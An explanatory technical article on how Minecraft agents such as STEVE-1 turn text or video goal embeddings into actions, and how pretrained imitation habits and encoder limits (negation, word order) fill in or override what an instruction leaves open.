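# Underspecified goal embeddings and how pretrained behaviour fills in what an instruction leaves open

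## What does it mean to give an agent a goal as an embedding?

An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder, usually a neural network, assigns to a text, image or video so that similar items get similar lists. Some AI agents receive their instructions in this form. A user types "chop a tree", or picks a short clip of somebody chopping one, and an encoder converts it into a few hundred numbers. This list is a *goal embedding*, and it is the only information the agent has about what it should achieve.

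A goal embedding can represent anything a person can write or film, so nobody has to list the tasks in advance. But it rarely specifies everything the agent must do. "Chop a tree" doesn't specify which tree to chop, what tool to use, or what to do once the tree is down, yet the agent still has to choose an action at every moment. Agents that first learned by imitating people mostly fill these gaps with whatever people usually did in the recordings, which may not be what the user had in mind.

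### How an encoder matches a sentence to a clip

The standard measure of how alike two embeddings are is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. If every embedding has length 1, the dot product equals the cosine similarity.

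Suppose, with invented numbers, that an encoder gives "build a house" the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). Three clips then score as follows:

| Clip | Embedding | Similarity to "build a house" |
|---|---|---|
| A player builds a wooden hut | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.36 + 0.512 + 0 = 0.872 |
| A player builds a stone cottage | (0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | 0.36 + 0.512 + 0 = 0.872 |
| A player swims across a lake | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.48 − 0.48 + 0 = 0 |

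The sentence matches building but not swimming. It matches the hut and the cottage equally well because those clips differ only in the third number, where the sentence has a zero. Real embeddings are much longer, and a single number seldom represents a feature such as building material, but near-ties can arise in the same way.

A *contrastive encoder* learns its embeddings from matched pairs. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the best-known one, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for images, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every text with every image, giving N² scores. Training raises the N scores for true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. The batches held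 32,768 pairs, so each text was compared with its own image and 32,767 others.

Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption. They switched to matching whole texts with whole images because the model learned several times faster that way. This matters when such an embedding is later used as a goal, because the training only requires the encoder to keep the information that distinguishes each image-caption pair from the others in the batch.

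### Learning to act by imitation

A *policy* is a model that chooses actions from what it observes. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy on recordings of people. At each moment of a recording, the policy receives what the player saw and gives a probability to every possible action, and training pushes up the probability of the action the player took. Formally, training minimises the sum, over all moments t, of

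−log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

where π is the policy, o_1 to o_t are the observations so far and a_t is the recorded action.

The policy learns to copy how often people took each action. If 70 per cent of players in some situation walk to a tree and 30 per cent start digging, this sum is lowest when the policy gives the two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, regardless of which was the better idea. So without a goal, a cloned policy does what people tended to do in similar-looking situations, rather than standing still or acting at random. The probabilities it gives each action when it has no goal are its *behaviour prior*.

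A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a goal g as an additional input, so that π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) becomes π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, g). The goal can be a sentence, a number that identifies a task, or an embedding.

### Why Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which a player roams a landscape made of blocks, gathers materials, crafts tools and builds things. In *MINEDOJO*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) chose it for research on open-ended agents because it has no set reward to maximise and no storyline to follow, so a player can pursue almost any goal. They also collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos of people playing, totalling 33 years of footage.

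Requests in Minecraft also tend to leave details open. "Build a house" doesn't specify the size, material or site, or mention a door. Some test tasks are vague on purpose. One task in BASALT, a set of Minecraft tasks from 2021, calls for a "beautiful" waterfall and then an "aesthetic" picture of it. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still uses BASALT because it is hard to write down a reward for tasks like that.

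### VPT, a policy cloned from web video

Video PreTraining (VPT) is OpenAI's method for cloning behaviour from web video, and also the name of the resulting policy. Web videos show the screen but not the player's keypresses and mouse movements, so Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded these inputs. They used about 2,000 hours of the recordings to train a separate model to infer the player's action at each frame. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one because the model can use later frames, and it identified 90.6 per cent of keypresses correctly on recordings outside its training set. Baker and colleagues then searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", found some 270,000 hours of video and kept about 70,000 clean hours. They labelled these with inferred actions and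 trained the policy to imitate the players. The policy uses a mouse and keyboard, as a person does, at 20 actions a second, and its basic form has no input for a goal.

In a new world, with an hour to play, VPT chops trees, makes planks from the logs and occasionally makes a crafting table, which most better tools require. It also picks flowers, hunts animals and eats them, swims, kills zombies at night and takes items from village chests. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) describes VPT's default behaviour as running around and exploring. VPT does recognisably human things but produces little. It makes 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the human contractors.

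This default depends on the recordings. When Baker and colleagues continued the cloning on ten-minute sessions in which contractors had to build a basic house, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables and went on to craft stone tools. OpenAI adds that it sometimes built a rudimentary shelter. The policy had no goal input before or after, so the difference came from the behaviour it was copying.

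### MineCLIP, an encoder for Minecraft video

MineCLIP is a contrastive model with a text encoder and a video encoder that takes 16 consecutive frames. Fan and colleagues adapted it from CLIP and trained it on 640,000 clips from their video collection, each paired with the words the narrator was speaking at the time. Narration is a noisy label, since players often talk about something other than what is on the screen.

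Fan and colleagues also trained agents with plain CLIP's similarity scores as the reward, and those agents succeeded in 0 per cent of attempts at all eight tasks that involved animals or monsters. They guess that Minecraft's creatures look too little like real ones. MineCLIP did much better, and its judgements of finished attempts matched people's almost perfectly on four tasks: finding a Nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game), finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet. A person can check any of those at a glance, so the agreement is weak evidence that MineCLIP could distinguish a house the user wanted from one the user did not.

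Newer agents outperform VPT. Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) does better than the VPT agent that learned from recordings alone, using a hundredth of the data. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) applied behaviour cloning to 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. Ryu and colleagues obtained an iron pickaxe with an agent that had no rewards or recordings of expert actions, but had a video model that showed it what expert play looks like. VPT and MineCLIP remain more useful for studying what fills in a vague goal, because their weights are public and researchers have compared VPT's behaviour with and without a goal.

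### Input, reward or target

An embedding can steer an agent by serving as an input to a policy trained to imitate people. In STEVE-1, which Lifshitz and colleagues built from VPT and MineCLIP, the policy receives the goal embedding and the screen at every step. It chooses actions based on what human players did on the way to similar outcomes, so all of its behaviour comes from human play.

An embedding can also serve as a reward. Fan and colleagues encode the latest 16 frames of the agent's play with MineCLIP's video encoder and score the agent by how closely the frames match the sentence describing the goal. The agent tries different actions, and training reinforces those that score well. Its behaviour need not resemble human play, so there is much less reason to expect human habits where the sentence doesn't specify what to do.

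When a goal embedding is used as a target for a planner, it represents an outcome that the planner works towards using a model that predicts what the agent will see. *Act2Goal*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, takes a similar approach with a robot policy that combines such a model with a target image.

### Filling in and overriding

A goal is *underspecified* when several behaviours satisfy it equally well but the user would not accept all of them. Suppose a user asks for a house and pictures a stone cottage on a hill. A dirt hut by the river also satisfies the request, though it may disappoint the user. An imitator that can build either has to place some block first, and without further information it will tend to place the block that players in its recordings usually placed. This is *filling in*, where the behaviour prior determines which of the behaviours that fit the goal the agent carries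 out.

*Overriding* occurs when the agent follows its behaviour prior despite something the goal specifies. In an early experiment with a version of VPT that accepted text, Baker and colleagues asked for a wooden pickaxe when the agent had the materials for a stone one. The agent often did the usual thing and made the stone one, even though the word "wooden" ruled it out.

Filling in and overriding look alike from the outside, because in both cases the agent does what players usually do. The difference is whether the result satisfies the request as given. Adding detail to the request helps with filling in but does little for overriding, where the agent already has the detail and acts against it. Reducing overriding requires giving the goal more weight when the agent chooses actions.

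Some failures look like overriding but have another cause. The agent may lack the skill. Before its extra training on house-building sessions, VPT never got beyond the crafting table, so a request for a stone tool would have failed however strongly the goal influenced the policy. The encoder may also lose the detail. If it gives "wooden pickaxe" and "stone pickaxe" almost the same embedding, the policy receives a goal that barely specifies the material and has to fill it in. Watching the agent play can't distinguish these causes, so one has to compare the embeddings or check whether the agent can make the item under other conditions.

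### Two meanings of "prior"

Papers on these agents use the word "prior" for two different parts. Baker and colleagues call the pretrained policy a "behavioral prior". Lifshitz and colleagues use "prior" for a small network in STEVE-1 that turns the embedding of a sentence into the embedding of a matching video, but they also say the policy falls back on its "prior behavior" when it fails to follow an instruction. Saying that the prior caused a failure could therefore mean either that the network translated the sentence into a bad goal, or that the goal was fine and the policy drifted back to its default.

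The *behaviour prior* is how likely a pretrained policy is to take each action in a situation when it has no goal. The *text-to-goal model* is the network in STEVE-1 that turns a text embedding into a video embedding. Both can fill in details the user left open. The text-to-goal model can do this when it outputs one of the many video embeddings that would suit a sentence, and the behaviour prior can do it later, at every keypress.

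## How does STEVE-1 turn a sentence into behaviour in Minecraft?

STEVE-1 is VPT with an extra input for a goal embedding. When a user types "chop a tree", the sentence reaches the policy in three steps:

1. MineCLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into a text embedding.
2. The text-to-goal model turns the text embedding into a video embedding, similar to the one MineCLIP would give a short clip of somebody chopping a tree.
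3. The policy takes this video embedding and the screen, and chooses key presses and mouse movements until the user changes the goal.

A user can also skip the first two steps by picking a 16-frame clip, less than a second of play, which MineCLIP's video encoder turns into a video embedding.

The agent has to fill in everything that "chop a tree" leaves unspecified. The encoder, the text-to-goal model and the policy can each supply part of it.

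### A design borrowed from DALL·E 2

Lifshitz and colleagues took this design from DALL·E 2, the image generator that Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) describe in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. DALL·E 2 first generates a CLIP image embedding from a caption, and then an image from the embedding. If y is the caption, x the image and z the image's embedding, then

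P(x | y) = P(x, z | y) = P(z | y) P(x | z, y)

The first equality holds because CLIP always gives the same image the same embedding, so adding z to x adds nothing new. The second is the chain rule of probability. STEVE-1 replaces the image with a trajectory τ, which is a sequence of observations and actions, and z becomes the MineCLIP embedding of the trajectory's last 16 frames:

p(τ | y) = p(z | y) p(τ | z)

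The text-to-goal model provides p(z | y) and the policy provides p(τ | z). The sentence y no longer appears in the policy term, so the formula is exact only if z contains everything in the sentence that affects behaviour. DALL·E 2's image generator can take the caption alongside the embedding, although Ramesh and colleagues found that this did little to recover the aspects of language that CLIP misses. STEVE-1's policy never receives the sentence, so if a user types "chop a tree but leave the birches" and z doesn't capture the second half, the policy cannot recover it.

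Ramesh and colleagues also generated several images from the same embedding to see which details changed, since those were the ones the embedding left out. Variations of one painting all kept its clock and surreal style, which were in the embedding, but differed in less essential details, which the image generator had to make up. STEVE-1's policy also has to fill in what its embedding leaves out, but it does so with actions instead of pixels.

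### From the sentence to a text embedding

MineCLIP's text encoder places "chop a tree" near video clips in which players said similar things. To build the training pairs, Fan and colleagues searched video transcripts for the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items. They extended each match to between 16 and 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cut a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around a random moment in that stretch of speech.

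An instruction to chop a tree in Minecraft doesn't specify the kind of tree or whether to use an axe or bare hands. But if most players who talked about chopping trees were punching oaks at the start of a game, the text embedding should be closer to that scene than to one of a player felling a jungle tree with a diamond axe. The encoder therefore gives the words a typical meaning, learned from what was on screen when people used them.

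### From the text embedding to a video embedding

The policy learned only from video embeddings, so the text-to-goal model has to convert the text embedding into a video embedding. This model, a *conditional variational autoencoder*, draws 512 random numbers from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, combines them with the text embedding and outputs a video embedding. The same sentence can therefore give a different video embedding with each new draw.

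The network learns from sentences paired with matching clips. One term of its loss pushes the output towards the clip's actual embedding. The other keeps the codes that the network uses in training close to the Gaussian distribution, so that random draws from that distribution produce sensible embeddings after training.

Any clip of a player chopping a tree shows a particular tree from a particular distance, with or without an axe. To the extent that MineCLIP's video embeddings capture such details, the text-to-goal model has to supply them, and it can only base them on the clips it was trained on. Lifshitz and colleagues labelled about 2,000 of these clips by hand, 27 minutes of play in total, using a web app that showed 16 frames from a random point in their recordings. They then had GPT-3.5 write 8,000 more instructions. For each of the 10,000 sentences, they searched recorded gameplay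 for the five clips whose embeddings were closest to the sentence's embedding, which added 50,000 sentence-clip pairs. Most of the clips were therefore selected using MineCLIP, so the tree-chopping scenes it places closest to a sentence also shaped the text-to-goal model.

The timing of the clips mattered a lot. Many of the automatically selected ones showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, and when STEVE-1 received a goal clip like that, it avoided breaking blocks. Lifshitz and colleagues fixed this by taking each clip eight frames (0.4 seconds) later, when the player was more likely to have completed the action. They left the instructions unchanged. With the earlier clips, an agent told to "chop a tree" could have learned to hit the trunk without breaking it.

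Lifshitz and colleagues found that using a text-to-goal model worked better than the simpler approach of training the policy on text embeddings, either alone or mixed with video embeddings. The comparison is a little unfair to the simpler approach, because only about 2 per cent of the training data had text embeddings, even after they added automatically labelled examples. Ramesh and colleagues got a similar result with images. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, their system scored 7.99 with the intermediate model and 16.55 when they fed text embeddings to a generator that expected image embeddings.

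Lifshitz and colleagues retrained the text-to-goal model without any instructions containing "dirt" or "dig", which made up about a tenth of the total. STEVE-1 could still dig holes and collect dirt on request. Performance fell slightly on all tasks, which they attributed to the smaller training set. The text-to-goal model had apparently learned a general way to convert text embeddings into video embeddings, while MineCLIP supplied the meaning of "dirt". The experiment doesn't show that STEVE-1 can perform tasks absent from its training, because both MineCLIP and the policy had still learned from many examples of digging.

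### From the video embedding to key presses

VPT turns each frame into a list of features and passes these to a transformer, a network that processes sequences, which predicts the next action. STEVE-1 adds the goal to the features x_t of every frame:

x_t → x_t + W z + b

Here z is the video embedding, and the policy learns the matrix W and the list of numbers b during fine-tuning. At run time STEVE-1 also applies guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the policy's outputs with and without the goal.

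The video embedding represents a tree being chopped, but it contains no route from the agent's current position. The policy has to find or choose a tree, walk around any pond in the way, aim at the trunk and hold down the attack button for long enough. It fills in these steps from what players tended to do before similar-looking moments.

The policy also determines when the agent stops. The goal embedding doesn't change when the tree falls, so the agent has no signal that it has finished, and if told to "chop a tree" it can easily go on to chop more. Lifshitz and colleagues' tests reward this, since they score gathering by how many items the agent collects in two and a half minutes.

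### Hindsight relabelling

To learn all this, the policy needs recordings in which every moment has a goal attached, and the recordings of Minecraft play don't come with any. *Hindsight relabelling* creates the goals afterwards, by treating whatever the player later reached as the goal the player was pursuing. Lifshitz and colleagues use a version they call packed hindsight relabelling:

1. Take a stretch of 640 timesteps, or 32 seconds, from a recording.
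2. Draw a random number between 15 and 200 and move forward by that many timesteps. Repeat this until the end of the stretch. If the first three draws are 120, 190 and 60, the chosen timesteps are 120, 310 and 370.
3. Take the MineCLIP embedding of the 16 frames at each chosen timestep.
4. Use that embedding as the goal for every timestep since the previous chosen one. Timesteps 121 to 310 all receive the embedding from timestep 310.
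5. Train the policy to predict the player's action at each timestep from the screen so far and the goals so far.

Suppose the player is chopping a tree at timestep 310. The policy then learns that what the player did from timestep 121 onwards is a way to get to tree-chopping. The method is "packed" because one stretch contains several goals in a row, which also teaches the policy to switch when the goal changes. The training loss is the same as in ordinary behaviour cloning, with the goals added as an input:

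−log p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, z_1, …, z_t)

These labels record what happened, which may not be what the player wanted. A player on the way to a village might chop a tree because it stood in the path, and the walk still counts as a demonstration of how to chop a tree. If the player stopped to hit a sheep first, that becomes part of the demonstration too. Over millions of frames, rare detours average out, but the policy learns common habits as part of reaching the goal.

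The 200-timestep limit puts every training goal at most ten seconds ahead. Lifshitz and colleagues also tried limits of 100, 300 and 400, and performance peaked at around 200. With longer gaps, the player's actions are less related to the moment used as the goal.

Choosing goals at random is crude, and two later teams improved on it. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*, ran VPT over recordings without a goal and measured how badly it predicted each action. They cut the recording wherever the error jumped well above its recent average, on the theory that the player had just switched to a different activity. Pretrained habits are the poorest guide to what comes next at these moments, so an instruction is most useful there. Because some switches don't produce a jump in the error, the team also used the game's record of events such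 as mining a block. Retraining STEVE-1 on these segments raised its success rates by an average of 52.1 per cent in relative terms. Three of the twelve tasks account for most of that average, including one that rose from 18.8 to 47.9 per cent, while several others barely changed.

Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, found a more extreme version of the problem in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. A player can place a table, make a pickaxe and make a sword in three consecutive steps, and random intervals group these under one goal. Splitting gameplay at events instead worked as well or better on all four tasks they tested.

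### The training data

The policy learned from 54 million frames, about a month of continuous play. Some 39 million came from contractors OpenAI had paid to play. Lifshitz and colleagues drew these frames equally from recordings of three tasks: building a house from nothing, building a house from random starting materials, and obtaining a diamond pickaxe. A contractor who chops a tree in these recordings probably needs wood for a wall or a tool, so STEVE-1 mostly learned that kind of tree-chopping.

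The other 15 million frames came from VPT agents playing by themselves. To make this footage more varied, Lifshitz and colleagues switched between versions of VPT at random and occasionally turned the agent to face a new direction. VPT's behaviour prior therefore enters STEVE-1 through both the weights that fine-tuning starts from and more than a quarter of the frames it imitates.

Fine-tuning made slightly less than three passes through the data. It cost $60, the price of renting a machine with eight graphics processors for 12 hours in May 2023, and used about 1 per cent as much computation as had gone into VPT.

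### Where the ability comes from

Given how little fine-tuning this is, Lifshitz and colleagues suspected that most of STEVE-1's abilities came from pretraining. To check, they fine-tuned four policies on 100 million frames each. One started from random weights, and the others started from the basic VPT model, VPT after further cloning on early-game play, and VPT after reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever earns reward as the agent practises. The policy that started from random weights collected dirt fairly well but, unlike the three pretrained ones, could not find and chop down trees. The version with reinforcement learning was generally the best, so the most helpful habits needn't come purely from imitating people.

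Park and colleagues repeated this test in Crafter, where they had rebuilt VPT, MineCLIP and STEVE-1. Few people have recorded themselves playing Crafter, so their version of VPT imitates agents that learned by reinforcement learning. One agent, Survival, learned to unlock the game's achievements and stay alive. Another, Gathering, received extra reward for collecting items. Park and colleagues pretrained one policy on each agent's play and one on a mixture, fine-tuned all of them in the same way and gave each the same hand-written planner, which splits a long task into short instructions. They ran 100 attempts per task:

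| Starting point | Iron pickaxe | Iron sword | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Pretrained on Gathering | 11% | 6% | 0% |
| Pretrained on Survival | 28% | 34% | 3% |
| Pretrained on both | 44% | 46% | 7% |

The result for random weights may be unfairly low. Park and colleagues fine-tune the transformer by training small additions to its weights while keeping the original weights fixed, and they used the same settings in every row. Without pretraining, those fixed weights would be random.

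Two of the three pretrained policies, Gathering and Survival, were almost equally good at the game before fine-tuning, scoring 94 and 98 out of 100 across its 22 achievements. Their habits differed more, with the Gathering policy crafting duplicate tools about 40 times per game and the Survival policy about 8 times. After the same fine-tuning and with the same planner, their success rates differed by a factor of two and a half on the pickaxe and more than five on the sword. This suggests that a policy's default habits, and not only its skills, affect how well it later follows instructions.

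Training on more data also helped different tasks at different rates. Distance travelled improved little after 20 million frames, probably because running around is close to what VPT already does. The amount of wood and dirt collected stayed roughly flat until 60 million frames and then rose quickly.

### How much the goal changes behaviour

The goal has a large effect. With a suitable sentence, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt as a VPT agent without a goal, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood, and it travelled 4.3 times as far. These ratios depend heavily on what VPT does without a goal. It picks up almost no dirt, so collecting 75 times as much is easy, but it already chops trees, so the ratio for wood is smaller.

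A better comparison is with the earlier version of VPT that accepted text. STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times as much dirt, 4.4 times as much wood and 8.1 times as many seeds as that agent, in half the playing time. When the instruction was about something other than a given item, STEVE-1 also collected less of that item than VPT did without a goal, so the goal suppresses some default behaviour as well as encouraging what the user asked for. Each instruction had only ten trials, which is enough to establish differences this large but not to rank similar instructions.

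### Steps that the agent does not fill in

STEVE-1 can fail when a prompt leaves out a necessary earlier step. When Lifshitz and colleagues gave it a clip of a tower being built but no blocks to build with, it almost never succeeded. When they used a clip of someone collecting dirt as the prompt for the first 1,500 timesteps and the tower clip for the next 1,500, it built a tower in 50 per cent of attempts. Similarly, having the agent gather logs first raised its success rate at making wooden planks from near zero to 70 per cent.

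When told to "build a tower", STEVE-1 doesn't fetch blocks first as a person would, even though VPT's recordings contain plenty of people doing so. The likely reason is the ten-second limit on goals. Players usually already have the blocks ten seconds before they are seen building a tower, so fine-tuning rarely links the tower to the digging that came before it. The policy can fill in how to do something within reach, but the user or a planner has to supply a missing earlier step.

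The same pattern appears in Crafter, where Park and colleagues' agent made an iron pickaxe in none of 100 attempts when given only the final goal. It succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts when a language model split the task into steps, and in 44 per cent when the hand-written planner did. The planner wasn't enough by itself, since the success rate was only 5 per cent when a language model chose the individual actions under it.

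### Why a longer prompt collects more dirt

The wording of a request can matter as much as splitting it up. Lifshitz and colleagues counted the dirt that STEVE-1 collected after five different prompts:

| Prompt | Dirt collected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
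| "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt", followed by "gather a ton of dirt" and "collect dirt" | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

Lifshitz and colleagues wrote longer prompts by stringing together related terms, as people do with image generators, to make the request more specific. With the longest dirt prompt, STEVE-1 collected 2.9 times as much dirt as it did with "get dirt". With similar prompts for wood and seeds, it collected 1.6 times as much wood and 3.3 times as many seeds as it did with the short versions.

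The dirt prompt may not be more specific. If longer prompts add information, users can specify more of what they want by writing more. But longer prompts may only strengthen the signal, in which case users would get more of the same behaviour and the policy would still fill in the details.

The seed prompt adds information missing from "collect seeds", because it begins with "break tall grass", which is how players get seeds in Minecraft. The wood prompt is mostly a list of synonyms ("chop down the tree, gather wood, pick up wood, chop it down, break tree"), and it had the smallest effect. Both results fit the idea that longer prompts help by adding information. The dirt prompt fits less well, because it is also mostly synonyms but nearly tripled the count. It does add a method ("dig hole") and a quantity ("a ton"). The quantity might matter, since a single block of dirt already satisfies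 "get dirt", but the agent doesn't stop after one block with the short prompt either.

Length could be part of the explanation. MineCLIP learned from stretches of speech at least 16 tokens long. The long prompt is about that length, while "get dirt" is far shorter. The encoder may produce a cleaner embedding for text that resembles its training data. For dirt, a stronger or cleaner signal seems more likely to me than extra information, but the experiment changed wording and length together, so it can't separate the two explanations. A further test could use "get dirt" repeated eight times, which adds length without information, and "dig a hole for dirt", which adds information with little extra length.

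### Which later agents kept the design

Several newer agents use STEVE-1 or its design. Park and colleagues copied all three parts for Crafter. *WISE* (Cheng and Chen, 2026) adds a memory of what the agent has seen and a scheduler that reorders tasks, but STEVE-1 still carries out each short instruction.

Others have replaced the text or clip embedding. In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) give their Minecraft agent a picture from a different world with the target marked in it. In their tests, the target starts out of view, and touching the wrong kind of object counts as failure. Their agent succeeded in 39 per cent of mining tasks, against 0.5 per cent for STEVE-1 with text goals, even after they trained STEVE-1 further on the same demonstrations. In *ZETA*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built an agent for Grand Theft Auto V around a vision-language model, which takes both text and images.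 The current instruction stays in the input as ordinary text while the model chooses controller inputs, so the policy can use the words directly rather than depend on an embedding to preserve them.

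## What does a goal embedding fail to say?

Text goals usually contain too little detail and video goals too much. A user who types "build a tower" leaves out the site, the material, the height and the method. A user who picks a clip of somebody building a tower includes all of these, but has no way to mark which ones matter. Suppose the clip shows a player stacking logs in a snowy forest:

| Detail | "Build a tower" | The clip |
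|---|---|---|
| Material | Not specified | Logs |
| Site | Not specified | A clearing in a snowy forest |
| Height | Not specified | Four blocks so far |
| Method | Not specified | Jump and place a block underfoot |
| Camera | Not specified | Points at the ground |
| When to stop | Not specified | Not specified |

The agent has to fill in details that the sentence leaves out, whereas the clip requires it to work out which details to ignore. The user probably doesn't care about the snow but may well care about the logs.

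### What a sentence leaves out

STEVE-1 often did better when its goal was given as a video clip than as a sentence. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest this is because the text-to-goal model may translate sentences badly and because text is "inherently more ambiguous" than video. One remedy they propose is to give the text-to-goal model the agent's current view. It could then turn "chop a tree" into an embedding of the kind of tree in front of the agent, instead of the kind common in its training clips.

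An experiment with sound suggests that ambiguity is only part of the problem. *STEVE-Audio* (Lenzen, Raut and Melnik, 2024) trained a contrastive model on the sound and video of Minecraft play. It also trained a network to convert sound embeddings into the video embeddings STEVE-1 accepts, and left STEVE-1's policy unchanged. With a sound as its goal, the agent collected 8 times as much dirt and 17.7 times as much sand as it did with text.

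Yet sound specifies a task vaguely. Placing dirt sounds much like digging it, and on three tasks that involved placing blocks, sound generally did much worse than text or video. Lenzen and colleagues think sound did well at gathering because game sounds match what is on the screen more closely than the narration MineCLIP learned from. They also did little to tune the prompts, which probably hurt the text results, since longer prompts helped STEVE-1 a lot elsewhere. Still, an ambiguous goal can work very well if the behaviour it most often accompanies is the one the user wants.

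### What the encoder loses from a sentence

Details that the user does include can disappear before they reach the policy. "Dye the white sheep red" and "dye the red sheep white" contain the same words but mean opposite things. Contrastive training does little to teach an encoder the difference. Captions are typically long and detailed, so a *bag of words* (a caption's words without their order) is enough to find the right image in a training batch, as *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) explains. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained an example with the colours swapped. Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026), in *Concrete Jungle*, also blame a shortage of training examples that differ in such subtle ways.

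Winoground, a test of 400 items, measures this directly. Each item has two images and two captions made of the same words. In one item, for example, the captions reverse who kisses whom. An encoder passes an item if it matches each image to its own caption and each caption to its own image. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) tested three versions of CLIP and two of a similar model, SigLIP. The five encoders passed only 7 to 12 per cent of the items.

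Part of this failure comes from the scoring. One image may be closer to both captions because it shows their shared content more clearly, so it is chosen for both. Anudeep and Poddar removed the component the two captions share, which raised the pass rate to between 28 and 37 per cent. In every item that still failed, at least one image scored higher with the wrong caption. Guessing would get both images right 25 per cent of the time, so the encoders retained little usable information about who does what to whom. They did better on ColorSwap, a test of which colour belongs to which object, with pass rates of 33 to 67 per cent after the same correction. However, the correction requires both captions, and an agent usually receives only the one its user typed.

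CLIP-type models also handle negation poorly. On a four-way multiple-choice test in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), most of them scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the best result was 39 per cent. Newer models did no better. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7 per cent of training captions contain a negation, so the encoder is trained on few examples of how "no" changes what a caption describes. A player who types "dig, but not near the lava" may therefore get an embedding that is closer to lava than if the warning had been left out. The embeddings still hold some information about negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation, and made CLIP respond to "no" by adjusting embeddings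 along it, without retraining.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, offer a proof that it is, for any encoder that turns each text and image into one vector of length 1 and compares them by cosine similarity. They argue that such an encoder cannot represent basic image content and also correctly represent attributes, spatial relations or negation. For attributes, the argument has three steps:

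1. A picture of a car and a ball should be similar to both "car" and "ball" and dissimilar to everything else. The best embedding for it points in the direction of car + ball, the sum of the two separate embeddings.
2. A red car should stay close to other cars but move a little towards "red". Its embedding is therefore (1 − δ) car + p red, where δ is small. If balls are as strongly associated with red as cars are, a red ball is (1 − δ) ball + p red, with the same p.
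3. A red car beside a black ball is then proportional to (1 − δ)(car + ball) + p red + q black. A black car beside a red ball gives exactly the same sum, so the encoder can't distinguish the two scenes.

The second step assumes that "red" shifts a car and a ball in the same direction, apart from random noise. Real encoders don't appear to work this way. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers to read the colour or other attribute of a given object from the embedding of a two-object scene. The classifiers were right 95 to 100 per cent of the time on combinations they had not seen in training. CLIP itself was right only 50 to 56 per cent of the time when choosing between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, where chance is 50 per cent.

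So CLIP's embeddings contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but comparing a text embedding with an image embedding doesn't use it. Koishigarina and colleagues recovered much of this information by applying a learned linear transformation to the text embeddings. The proof therefore describes an idealised encoder better than it describes CLIP, and it doesn't limit what another network can extract from a real embedding. Kang and colleagues kept more than one vector, comparing every word with every patch of the image and training a small network to score the result. This raised accuracy on a test of spatial relations from 31 to 64 per cent.

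This suggests that STEVE-1 would lose more information when its goal is given as a sentence than as a clip. Its policy takes the video embedding as an input and doesn't compare it with any text, so it could in principle learn to use everything the embedding contains. A sentence first passes through the text-to-goal model, which learned mostly from clips that MineCLIP had selected. If MineCLIP has CLIP's weakness, it would have chosen clips of the wrong sheep about as often as the right one. None of these studies tested MineCLIP, so this remains a prediction. An easy way to check it would be to compare the video embeddings that STEVE-1 produces for the two sentences.

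### What a clip shows that the user did not mean

STEVE-1 can pick out the wrong part of a goal even when no text is involved. Lifshitz and colleagues say that one of its most common mistakes is to overgeneralise. If they show it a clip of someone punching a cow, it may run to the nearest animal, whatever its species, and punch that.

They relate this to *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. STEVE-1 can find an animal, walk up to it and hit it, but it may hit a pig when the instruction is to punch a cow. Hindsight relabelling could easily produce this mistake. In most recordings of a player punching a cow, the cow was probably also the nearest animal. "Punch the cow" and "punch the nearest animal" predict the same actions in those recordings, so imitation does not train the policy to favour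 the first.

Loose matching helps when the exact request is impossible. If the clip shows an oak and the agent is in a spruce forest, chopping a spruce is usually better than wandering off or doing nothing. Lifshitz and colleagues note that the blocks and items in a clip are very often missing from the agent's surroundings, and they attribute the agent's ability to cope to MineCLIP's embeddings. Loose matching does harm when the requested target is present alongside something similar, such as a cow standing just behind a pig, because the agent may choose the wrong animal.

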